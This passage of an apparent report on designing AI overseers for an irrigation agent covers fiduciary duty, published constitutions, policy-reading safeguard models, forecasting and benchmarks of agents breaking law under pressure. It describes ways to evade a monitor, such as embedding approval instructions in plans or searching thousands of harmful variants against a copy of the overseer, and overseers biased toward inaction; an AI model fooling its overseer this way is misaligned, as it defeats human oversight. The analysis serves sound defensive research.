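A user who can't list all her wishes might refer to a body of law that already deals with vague instructions. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) suggests fiduciary duty, which obliges trustees, company directors and financial advisers to act in someone else's interests.

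He gives the example of a woman who asks an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. It takes enormous risks, since a small chance of a fortune can raise the average. The developers change the goal to maximising the probability that she will have a comfortable minimum. She retires rich on paper, but with investments that she cannot sell without destroying their value. Each rewording fixes one problem but leaves another. In the next version, she adds that the adviser must act as her fiduciary, so the goal draws on thousands of court decisions about what loyal advisers do and don't do.

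To test whether language models understood the duty, Nay started with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of it, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then broke each opinion into steps, each containing a situation, an action and the court's view of that action (positive, negative or unsure). The model also helped filter out unsuitable cases, leaving just over 500 opinions with a median of seven steps each.

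The models being tested saw only the situation and the action, and had to predict the court's view. Nay scored them on the steps where that view was positive or negative. Positive and negative views were about equally common, so a model that always gave the same answer would have been right about half the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | no usable confidence scores |
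| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 81% |

The results suggested rapid progress, which Nay expected to continue. Developers have long since replaced all three models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. It is also unclear what the test measured, because the model with the best score had written the labels and nobody had yet checked them by hand. Nay was arranging for paralegals to do so.

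In the published example, a case about a bank's retirement plan, the descriptions of the bank's actions include adding "expensive, poor-performing" funds and having "failed to monitor" investments. A model could guess from these words that the court disapproved, without knowing anything about fiduciary duty. An overseer would receive a plan in the agent's own words, which would be unlikely to include such criticism. Three of the example's six steps also describe what the plaintiffs alleged, which may differ from what the court found.

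Fiduciary duty would still be useful on the farm, because it would require the overseer to object if the agent hid the falling water level from the owner. But the duty requires the agent to serve the owner's interests without specifying what they are, so a loyal agent could defend any row of the table.

### Written constitutions and policies

Language models have made it practical to describe values at length in ordinary prose. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long account of the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The document contrasts guiding a model through clear rules and procedures with cultivating its judgement. Anthropic had previously relied on a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for a principle to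 apply it well in new situations.

The document keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses the document directly in training, to generate examples and to rank responses. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised since, has a similar role. It ranks instructions by source, so that OpenAI's rules outrank those of a business using the model, which outrank those of the business's customers. Under the Spec, models should consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

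Explaining a rule's reasons addresses Fuller's complaint that words make little sense without a purpose, but it also makes violations harder to prove. In *Claude's new constitution*, a summary of the full constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. An overseer could cite this to support either 150 or 380 cubic metres a day. The Model Spec's ranking would settle a conflict between the owner and the company that supplied the irrigation agent, but not one between two things the owner wants.

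Training a model on a document does not guarantee that the model will follow it. *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026* (2026), a blog post that reproduces Anthropic's introduction, includes the company's admission that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the ideals in the constitution. A separate overseer could therefore compare the model's conduct with the published text.

OpenAI has built a model for roughly this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download in two sizes. A user gives the model a written policy and some content, and the model reasons about whether the content violates the policy. The user can change the policy without retraining the model. A farm's owner could write that the agent should protect the orchard first and never take more than the farm's share of the aquifer's yearly gain, then revise the policy after a wet winter.

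OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which each model received several policies at once. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly to the same text. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%, and the ordinary model on which the larger safeguard model is based scored 32.5%. A classifier that OpenAI uses internally had the highest score, 52.2%.

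These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies, because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI did not report the number of policies. If there were five and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, and with ten policies it would mean about 93%. But errors will add up in the same way for an overseer that has to check an action against many norms at once.

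On two simpler collections of online content, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. An F1 score is high only if a classifier catches most violations and raises few false alarms. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends using a model that reads a policy when examples are scarce, the subject is subtle and speed matters less than an explanation. The farm fits these conditions quite well, since nobody has thousands of labelled decisions about its water and the overseer can take a few minutes.

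OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. So even when the reasoning seems sensible, an owner can't be sure that the model applied her policy.

Text from the operational system might also mislead such an overseer. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tried to make the model write "access granted" although its higher-ranking instructions forbade this unless a secret condition was met. The larger safeguard model passed 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, and both did worse than the ordinary models they came from. The test took place in chat, a use OpenAI does not recommend for the safeguard models. Still, an overseer has to read plans written by the agent it judges, and a plan could contain instructions to approve it.

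### Have language models made values easy to specify?

Long before these documents existed, some writers on AI risk argued that human values were too complicated for anyone to specify safely. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a device that brings about any outcome its user can describe but doesn't understand what the user wants. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its centre. The device grants the wish with a gas main explosion that throws her body into the air. He could have added that she must survive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and each further condition would still leave other bad outcomes possible. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares all of the wisher's standards for judging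 the result.

In "Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument" (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had largely overcome this difficulty. If someone describes the burning building to GPT-4 and asks whether the explosion is an acceptable rescue, it will answer no. Barnett thought that GPT-4 could judge most ordinary outcomes about as well as a typical person, so developers could use a model as a specification of human values by asking it to judge descriptions of outcomes. He considered this a real advance on a problem that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected to be harder, but he did not claim that it solved alignment as a whole.

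Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them, because they had always worried that a capable AI system would understand human values without caring about them. In a note added to his essay in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the story was about how complicated human values are, and was never meant to show that machines could not learn to predict them. Barnett answered that he had already separated understanding from motivation. His claim was about a third thing, a usable statement of human values that developers can consult and build into their systems.

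Part of the disagreement is about what people believed in the past, which matters little for building an overseer. Barnett's argument matters more for an overseer than for an agent, because an overseer mostly judges descriptions of outcomes. If he is right, a builder no longer needs to list everything the AI must not damage. An overseer built on a recent model would almost certainly object to saving the crop by draining the neighbours' wells, even if the owner had forgotten to mention the wells.

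This may not be enough, for two reasons. The first is that the model reproduces a typical person's judgement. That works for the burning building because nearly everyone agrees about it, but typical people would disagree about the five rows of the farm's table, so the model would still have to learn what this owner thinks.

The other reason is that agreement on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee agreement on cases that someone has searched for. Suppose an overseer catches 999 out of every 1,000 harmful plans. If the irrigation agent proposes one harmful plan, the overseer will almost certainly catch it. But if the agent generates 5,000 harmful variations and tests each against a copy of the overseer, about five will pass, assuming that the errors are independent. The agent can then submit whichever of those pumps the most water. Yudkowsky's wishing device is dangerous because it also searches,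 in its case through every possible outcome for one that meets the description. Barnett's evidence came from asking a model about situations that people had described, so it tells us little about how reliable the model's judgement would be under such a search.

### Judgements that change with the wording

A typical person's judgement is also harder to obtain from a model than Barnett's argument suggests, because the model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. In "Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making" (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave language models and people realistic dilemmas, including some in which breaking a moral rule would produce a better result overall. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse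 when the researchers reworded a question about acting as one about not acting.

Both biases appeared again with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and found that this training was the likely cause. If so, developers may be able to remove the biases, and newer models may already behave differently.

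If an overseer's preference for inaction stops the pumping in a drought, the orchard may die, even though the preference could look like prudence. The habit of answering "no" is easier to detect. An overseer could ask its model whether the agent should pump more, and then separately whether the agent should stay at the present rate. If the model answers "no" to both, the overseer should treat the case as undecided.

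The language of the question also matters. In "Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems" (2025), Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare. They compared the models' answers with those of people around the world, using 40 million decisions from an earlier online experiment. How closely a model matched human preferences varied considerably between languages. Choosing between pedestrians is very different from choosing between crops, so the results don't show how much a verdict on irrigation would vary by language.

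Some of this variation may be desirable. If Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are right that local customs fill the gaps in an instruction, the correct verdict should differ between communities. Farmers who share irrigation ditches in New Mexico have traditionally divided the losses in a dry year, while farmers elsewhere may expect whoever has used the water longest to take a full share first. An overseer's verdict should therefore take account of where the farm is, but it should not change merely because the owner's instruction has been translated from English into Spanish. A builder can test for this by changing only the language of the instruction, and then only the location of the farm.

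## Predicting long-run social and ecological effects

An overseer that knew exactly what the owner meant by a healthy farm would still have to predict the effects of the pumping. It might predict conditions a week ahead to protect the crop and several decades ahead to protect the water. Machines can already predict events a few seconds ahead in a small, well-known space.

### A robot that simulates before acting

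In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulator of the robot, its surroundings and nearby robots. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible next actions, looking ten seconds ahead for each, and rated how dangerous the outcomes were. The robot's arena was about two metres wide and contained a virtual hole. A second robot stood in for a human walking straight towards the hole without seeing it.

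The researchers explain the method with four possible actions, where 0 is safe and 10 is fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, risking a low-speed collision to keep the human out of the hole. In the experiment, the robot left its path, blocked the other robot and turned it away from the hole in every run.

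The researchers then added a second robot in need of rescue. They gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. Winfield (2014) reports that in 33 runs the rescuer saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it had time to save at least one. It would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other and turn round. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) reports that a later version with humanoid robots also switched targets in three of five trials. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) explains that the engine runs continuously, so the robot can change its decision every half second.

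Each forecast may have been good, but nothing made the robot stick to a decision. An overseer that kept updating its forecast could similarly approve the irrigation in the morning, stop it at noon and leave half the fields dry. Its builders could prevent some of this by letting it reverse a decision only when the new forecast differs substantially from the old one.

### Longer horizons and larger worlds

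The robot's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it would need twelve days to simulate twenty years of one plan. Computing speed is a smaller obstacle for groundwater, which moves slowly enough that a model can advance a month at a time and cover twenty years in 240 steps.

Missing knowledge is harder to deal with. The researchers told the robot where the hole was, but nobody has a complete map of the rock under a farm. The hydrologist John Bredehoeft (2005) estimated from a limited set of groundwater studies that new data showed the basic understanding of the site to be wrong in 20 to 30% of cases.

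Small errors also accumulate. Suppose farms pump 20 million cubic metres a year from an aquifer, and hydrologists believe that rain replaces all of it. If the true recharge is 5% lower, the aquifer will lose 20 million cubic metres over twenty years.

However, the overseer may not need to know the exact water level. In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Ashby requires only models accurate enough to rank the available actions. The error in the recharge estimate affects both forecasts, with and without the extra pumping, so it largely cancels when the overseer compares them. This no longer works near a threshold. If a neighbour's pump hangs just below the present water level, the same error could determine whether the overseer predicts that the extra pumping will leave that pump dry.

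People are also harder to predict when they are making predictions themselves. Winfield had two robots with consequence engines approach each other in a corridor. Each assumed the other would continue in a straight line. In one of five runs, they both turned into each other's path before getting past. Farmers who expect a pumping ban may pump as much as they can before it starts. An overseer that ignored this reaction could recommend a ban that made the water shortage worse.

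### Ten harmless approvals

The farm in the running example is too small to threaten a large aquifer. An extra 150 cubic metres a day for 100 days is 15,000 cubic metres, or 0.015% of an aquifer that holds 100 million. Suppose a much larger farm asks to pump an extra 0.5 million cubic metres a year from that aquifer. Suppose also that recharge equals present pumping, so the water level is steady. The table shows how much water remains if one such farm gets approval, and if ten do.

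| Years of extra pumping | One farm (million cubic metres left) | Ten farms (million cubic metres left) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 95 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75 |
| 10 | 95 | 50 |
| 20 | 90 | 0 |

One farm removes 10% of the aquifer's stored water in twenty years, or 0.5% a year, so ten such farms would empty it in that time. An overseer that approves any request for less than 1% of the storage a year would approve all ten. In a real aquifer, some of the water the farms pump might otherwise have flowed into springs and rivers. Storage would then fall more slowly, but the springs and rivers would shrink.

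The ecologist William Odum (1982) called this pattern the "tyranny of small decisions", a phrase he borrowed from the economist Alfred Kahn. One of Odum's examples was the loss of almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970. Landowners converted one small tract after another, without anyone planning the overall loss.

An overseer that sees only one farm's data cannot detect the pattern, however well it predicts that farm's effects. It could estimate what would happen if every farm in the same position received the same verdict, but the estimate depends on how many farms will apply. If it refuses every application as a precaution and only one farm ever applies for water, that farm loses its crop for little benefit.

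A shared register of approvals would help if every overseer approving withdrawals from the aquifer used it. The water authority might allow a total loss of 10 million cubic metres over twenty years. Each year, one farm could then take its full 0.5 million, or ten farms could take 50,000 each. The register would show how much had been approved, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the allowed loss among the farms.

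### What a distant loss is worth today

Suppose the overseer forecasts correctly that the extra pumping will cause a loss of $100 million in 100 years. To compare this with profits that the farms would make now, economists usually discount it:

```
present value = future loss / (1 + r)^t
```

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years.

| Discount rate | Present value of the loss |
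|---|---|
| 1% | $37 million |
| 3% | $5.2 million |
| 7% | $0.12 million |

If the pumping earns the farms $1 million in today's money, an overseer using a 7% discount rate would approve it and one using 3% would object, even though they would agree on every physical effect.

Governments use rates in this range. In 2003, the US government told its agencies to use both 3% and 7%. It revised the guidance to 2% in 2023, and in 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version. Economists who specialise in the subject recommended rates from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2%, in a survey by Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2018).

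Much of the disagreement over the discount rate is about ethics. One common formula for the rate is r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth of consumption per person, η reflects how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer, and δ is how much less we count people's welfare merely because it comes later. In his 2006 review of climate change, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year, mainly to allow for the chance that humanity will die out, and arrived at a discount rate of about 1.4%. William Nordhaus preferred higher rates that matched the returns people receive on investments.

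Martin Weitzman (1998) showed that uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use a low rate over long periods. If the three rates in the table are equally likely, the average present value is about $14 million. A constant rate of about 2% gives the same result, although the three rates average 3.7%. Averaging present values in this way is useful when people are unsure how fast the economy will grow, but less so when they disagree about what they owe to their great-grandchildren, because no forecast can settle that. The overseer needs to be given the rate in its specification, or at least to show how its verdict changes with the rate.

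### The cost of computing consequences

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that a robot that judges outcomes is easier to build than one that follows duties, because it can estimate consequences. Research on how much computation those estimates require is less encouraging.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) found that judging an action by hedonism requires less computation than judging it by consequentialism, which is based on results, or deontology, which is based on duties. He found the latter two equally complex. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) reports that Reynolds found that, in the worst case, both require time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

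Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended ethical judgements from single actions to whole plans. Stenseke and Balkenius report that in a later analysis by the same group, some duty-based tests took time proportional to the size of the problem, while the utilitarian test belonged to a class of problems with no known fast general method. They say this finding conflicts with Reynolds's result and that researchers still understand the subject poorly.

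Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, separates the computation needed to compare outcomes from the computation needed to predict them. He first imagines an oracle that immediately gives the value of any plan. To find the best single action out of n, the agent needs only n queries. If it may combine actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible plans, and more if the order matters. Four actions give 15 unordered plans or 64 ordered ones. Twenty actions give about a million unordered plans or 6.6 quintillion ordered ones, which would take about 210 years to check at a billion plans a second.

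Without the oracle, the agent also has to work out what causes what. Bayesian networks, which represent variables and the probabilities that link them, are a standard tool for this. Computing probabilities in an arbitrary network, whether exactly or approximately, is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

Changing surroundings make this harder. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where the children keep moving even when nobody is watching. An overseer that has to monitor ten wells with three sensors has a similar problem. No known fast method can even approximate the best way to allocate attention in every problem of this type.

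These results describe the worst cases, and many real problems are easier. For example, if each variable in a network depends only on the one before it, the computation is quick. Stenseke accepts that such simplifications can make the problem manageable, but warns that they aren't guaranteed to match reality. The farm's overseer might be able to treat rainfall, recharge and water level as a simple chain, but this would stop being accurate once falling water levels raised electricity costs and changed how much everyone pumped.

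An overseer also has an easier job than a planner. If it only needs to decide whether a proposed plan is acceptable, it doesn't have to compare all 6.6 quintillion plans to find the best one. It still has to predict what the proposed plan will do.

Stenseke and Balkenius tested another way to save effort. Their programs made 300 decisions in a simulation with ten situations, each offering several actions with randomly assigned values. One program tried every action and compared their values each time it made a decision. Another saved the best action for each situation as a rule and got equally good results with a twentieth of the computation. But the values never changed, and the programs could try a bad action without lasting harm. Trying every pumping rate on an aquifer might use up the water, and a rule that worked in a wet decade might fail in a dry one.

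### Systems without shortcuts

There may be no faster way to predict some systems than to follow them step by step, a property Stephen Wolfram (2002) called computational irreducibility. Wiles expects, but does not prove, that complex systems of rules have this property, so that lawmakers can discover the consequences of their rules only by running them. This is plausible for water law. A cap on each well might lead farmers to drill more wells. If lawmakers then tax wells, farmers might share them, and if lawmakers ban sharing, farmers might sell the land.

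Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but an overseer could still simulate a system step by step. Winfield's robot used a simulator that went through the steps faster than they happened in the world. The same approach could work for an irreducible system if the overseer had a complete model and an accurate starting point, which it will rarely have for a society.

A better reply is that the overseer may not need the details. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) studied cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour according to their neighbours' colours. They grouped cells into blocks and found simpler rules for how the blocks changed, even for some automata whose detailed behaviour is irreducible. Similarly, a hydrologist can calculate the change in total groundwater storage by subtracting the water pumped from the water regained, without tracing its path through the rock. This approach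 would not help much if the harm depended on one detail, such as a loophole that a single large company might discover.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even with unlimited computing power, an overseer would lack most of the facts that determine an action's effects over centuries. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Many ordinary acts change which people exist later, because they affect who meets whom and when people have children. Lenman concluded that we have almost no idea which acts have the best overall consequences, and that consequentialism is therefore a poor guide to action.

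In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves replied that many of these effects give us no reason to prefer either option. Before the bandit decides, sparing the woman is about as likely to prevent a future tyrant as to produce one. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel in expectation, leaving the foreseeable effect that she lives. By the same reasoning, an overseer can ignore the possibility that tonight's irrigation will delay a worker's journey home and so change whom he marries.

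Greaves thinks the reply fails in cases of what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Her example is giving to charities that save lives in poor countries, which may affect population growth in ways that could be good or bad. Refusing water to farms raises a similar problem, because some families might move to a city with an even worse water shortage, while others might switch to crops that need less water. Not knowing which effect is larger doesn't mean that they cancel out.

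An overseer can avoid some of this difficulty because it doesn't have to maximise the good of the whole future. The law of negligence generally makes people responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and an overseer could apply a similar limit. It could then object to a farm draining its neighbours' wells without predicting where the neighbours' grandchildren will live. This limit is sensible for one farm, but less satisfactory for a system asked to protect society in the long run, because remote effects are then part of its task.

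### Penalising impact

Some researchers have tried to reduce the need for detailed predictions with impact measures. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed one called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them:

```
adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing)
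```

R(a) is the reward for action a, and Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve extra goal i after taking action a. "Nothing" means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the irrigation agent earns a reward of 10 for pumping more and 0 for doing nothing. The extra goals are watering the orchard next year, supplying the neighbours and refilling the pond. If the agent does nothing, its scores for how well it could achieve these goals are 8, 6 and 6. If it pumps more, they fall to 7, 3 and 5. The changes add up to 5, a quarter of the original total of 20, so the penalty is a quarter of λ. If λ is 20, the penalty is 5 and pumping is still worthwhile. If λ is 60, the penalty is 15 and the agent does nothing.

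In the researchers' tests, agents in small grid worlds avoided irreversible side effects, such as pushing a box into a corner, even when the extra goals were random. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) proposed a related measure, relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making situations harder or impossible to reach.

These measures still require some prediction. The agent has to know that pumping now will leave less water for the neighbours later. The measure may also discount the future, and if the agent's estimates discount each day by 1%, a loss in twenty years counts for practically nothing. Ten agents that each receive a small penalty can still empty the aquifer together. An overseer could use an impact measure to flag unusual plans for closer study, but it would still need the register of approvals.

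### When to be cautious

The precautionary principle deals more directly with uncertainty. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Disagreement among hydrologists about the aquifer's recharge would therefore not by itself justify letting the farms continue the extra pumping. The damage could be irreversible, because some clay layers compact when they lose water and never hold as much again.

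Cass Sunstein (2005) objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because every option carries risks. Stopping the pumps may also cause serious harm if the farm goes bankrupt or an old orchard dies. An overseer that applied precaution only to proposed actions, and not to refusals, would overlook these harms.

Stephen Gardiner (2006) replied by limiting the principle to conditions adapted from John Rawls. In his version, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The threats must also be realistic. A profitable farm that wants a slightly larger harvest might meet these conditions, but a farm that will fail without the water would not, because its owner cares a lot about the gain.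 The narrower principle is easier to defend, but an overseer must understand the farm's finances to know whether it applies.

### How well language models forecast

Language models could provide some of the forecasts. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a test that includes questions about conflicts, economic statistics and politics. It scores forecasts with a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

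Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.081 after adjustment for question difficulty, where lower is better. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a 2025 forecasting tournament that covered about 60 events over one summer. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results probably understate what an overseer could now achieve.

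The short horizons matter more for the aquifer. ForecastBench includes questions that will take up to ten years to resolve, but it began in 2024, so by October 2025 researchers could have scored forecasts only about fifteen months ahead. Nobody can yet know how accurate a current model's twenty-year forecasts are. Evidence about people suggests that accuracy will depend on the subject. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists outperformed generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

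Researchers could try to test long-run predictions sooner by training a model only on material from before, say, 1990 and asking it about later decades. They would have to keep later knowledge out of both the training data and the questions, because a question about the internet in 2010 gives away part of the answer.

An overseer must also compare what would happen if it approved the pumping with what would happen if it refused, whereas most test questions are about whether something will happen. Only one of these futures will occur, so nobody can score the comparison directly. If farms with permission to pump more tend to have healthy crops, a model might predict that permission helps, but the water authority may simply have given permission to farms with better soil.

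### Language models in environmental review

Environmental impact assessment is an established way to make decisions with imperfect forecasts. The United States has required it for major federal actions since 1970. An agency describes the present state of a site, predicts the effects of a project and its alternatives, and considers how to reduce the damage. The law allows the agency to choose a harmful option as long as it examines the harm first. An overseer could require the same of an operational system.

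For decades, American regulations required agencies to consider the effects of "individually minor but collectively significant actions", a phrase that fits the ten farms. The White House office that issued these regulations rescinded them in 2025. That May, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to assess the separate oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. An overseer that checked only whether a review met American law could therefore approve a project whose wider effects nobody had studied.

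Language models may help with the paperwork for environmental reviews, which can run to thousands of pages. In "Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting" (2025), Rounak Meyur and colleagues tested five models on questions drawn from federal impact statements. Every model did best when given the exact passage containing the answer. Without that passage, the models did much better with a search tool that selected relevant extracts than with the whole document. The researchers concluded that the models had difficulty with both the length of the documents and the regulatory reasoning. Newer models handle long texts better, so the gap between using search and reading the whole document may have narrowed.

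The test measured how well models read predictions, but the predictions themselves may be wrong. Ralf Buckley (1991) compared quantified predictions in Australian impact statements with what later happened, and calculated an average accuracy of 44%. Accuracy was only 33% where the impact was worse than predicted. A model that learned to write impact statements from such examples might also learn to underestimate impacts.

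A model could use the same reading skills to help correct this. It could extract the old predictions and compare them with later measurements of water levels, traffic or wildlife, where agencies have kept them. If past statements for similar farms predicted that the water level would fall by one metre, and it usually fell by two, the overseer could adjust its forecast before considering the next request.

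## From a judgement to a decision to intervene

After interpreting the law and forecasting the effects of the pumping, the farm's overseer may still be unsure. It might estimate a 30% chance that the pumping is unlawful. That estimate should depend partly on how often agents propose unlawful actions. The overseer then has to decide whether to allow the pumping, report it or stop it, and the right decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

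### How often agents break the law

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents break European Union law when nobody asks them to. The researchers wrote 60 harmless office requests, each of which the agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, and expanded them into 600 variants. The requests covered data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. Agents act by calling tools, which are functions in other software. The researchers compared the values that the agent passed to each tool with a list of unlawful values, each with a citation to the relevant EU law. The scoring needed no AI judge because it relied on this list.

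Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the seven models, acting lawfully in 55.3% of trials. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B did worst, at 38.1%, and a smaller Qwen model did better than both larger ones. With Gemini only, the researchers also put the relevant EU articles into the prompt and told it to comply, which made almost no difference. All these rates are rough because the researchers had to discard trials in which the agent never called the necessary tool, including about 70% of trials in the worst category.

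A reminder about the law worked better in an evaluation of copyright compliance. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents on choosing images for a commercial web page, merchandise and an investor pitch. Half of the 200 images were in the public domain and half came from a commercial photo library. The researchers paired images that looked alike, so an agent could reliably tell them apart only by reading the copyright notice in a file's metadata.

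They varied the request in four ways. The table shows how often the 11 models, and 176 people without legal training, chose a copyrighted image.

| Request | Proprietary models | Open models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 38–44% | 45–50% | 33–40% |
| Reminder to respect intellectual property | 10–18% | 18–25% | 0–7% |
| Hurry | 40–48% | 48–55% | 33–39% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 20–38% | 52–67% | 46–50% |

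An agent that picked an image at random would break the law half the time, so the agents given no reminder did little better than chance. In about 45 of the 100 violations the researchers examined, the agent had never opened the metadata. In about 25 others, it had read the notice but lost track of it or assumed that the user already had a licence. Telling the proprietary models not to worry about licences made them more careful than saying nothing, perhaps because it drew their attention to licences. The figures for people are less certain because each comes from only about fifteen participants.

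The reminder may have helped because it prompted agents to look up a fact that settled the question. Quoting EU law would help less if the agent struggled to apply the law to its task. The copyright cases are easy for an overseer because it can read the notice on the chosen image before the agent publishes it.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, tested agents under pressure using MAC-Bench, a benchmark of 4,128 scenarios generated from 847 rules. The rules came from sources such as European and Chinese data protection law and computer security standards. Each scenario ran in a simulated workplace that logged everything the agents did, because a finished task can look fine even if the agent skipped a consent check.

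When requests were neutral, six models had compliance rates between 94% and 99%, on a measure that gives serious violations more weight. The researchers then had a supposed senior executive demand the work urgently. Under this pressure, twelve models had compliance rates between 18% and 52%, though they still completed more than 80% of their tasks. Every agent's prompt included a "Compliance Charter", which clearly wasn't enough to prevent violations. The experiment can't show how much the charter helped, because no agent was tested without it.

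GPT-4o's compliance under pressure also fell from 72.1% when it worked alone to 38.5% when it worked as a team of agents that delegated tasks to each other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent focused on its own part and none checked the whole. An overseer that saw only one agent's part could miss the same violations.

### Rare violations and frequent false alarms

All three tests made an unlawful option readily available, so they don't show how often agents break the law in ordinary work. Most of what an irrigation agent does, such as reading a moisture sensor, could hardly break any law. Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 actions are violations, and that the overseer catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions.

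| | Violations | Permissible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 |

The overseer finds 950 violations and misses 50, but it also raises 9,990 false alarms. Only about 9% of its flags are right. Checking every flag, at five minutes each, would take one person more than five months of full-time work.

The result follows from a short formula, where v is the share of actions that are violations, c is the share of violations that the overseer catches, and f is the share of permissible actions that it wrongly flags:

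```
share of flags that are right = v × c / (v × c + (1 − v) × f)
```

Changing only v gives very different results for the same overseer:

| Violations among all actions | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 98% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

An overseer tested on a benchmark where 40% of actions are violations would therefore look almost perfect, but on the farm it would send its owner a great many false alarms. Its flags would still be informative, since a flagged action in the main example is 87 times as likely to be a violation as an average action.

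If one action in 1,000 is a violation, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be right. Showing that an overseer is this good would take a test with roughly 3,000 permissible actions and no false alarms. The ComplianceAgent test, in which the system made no errors, included only five lawful texts. A system that wrongly flagged 45% of lawful texts would still have a one in twenty chance of clearing all five.

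### Choosing a threshold

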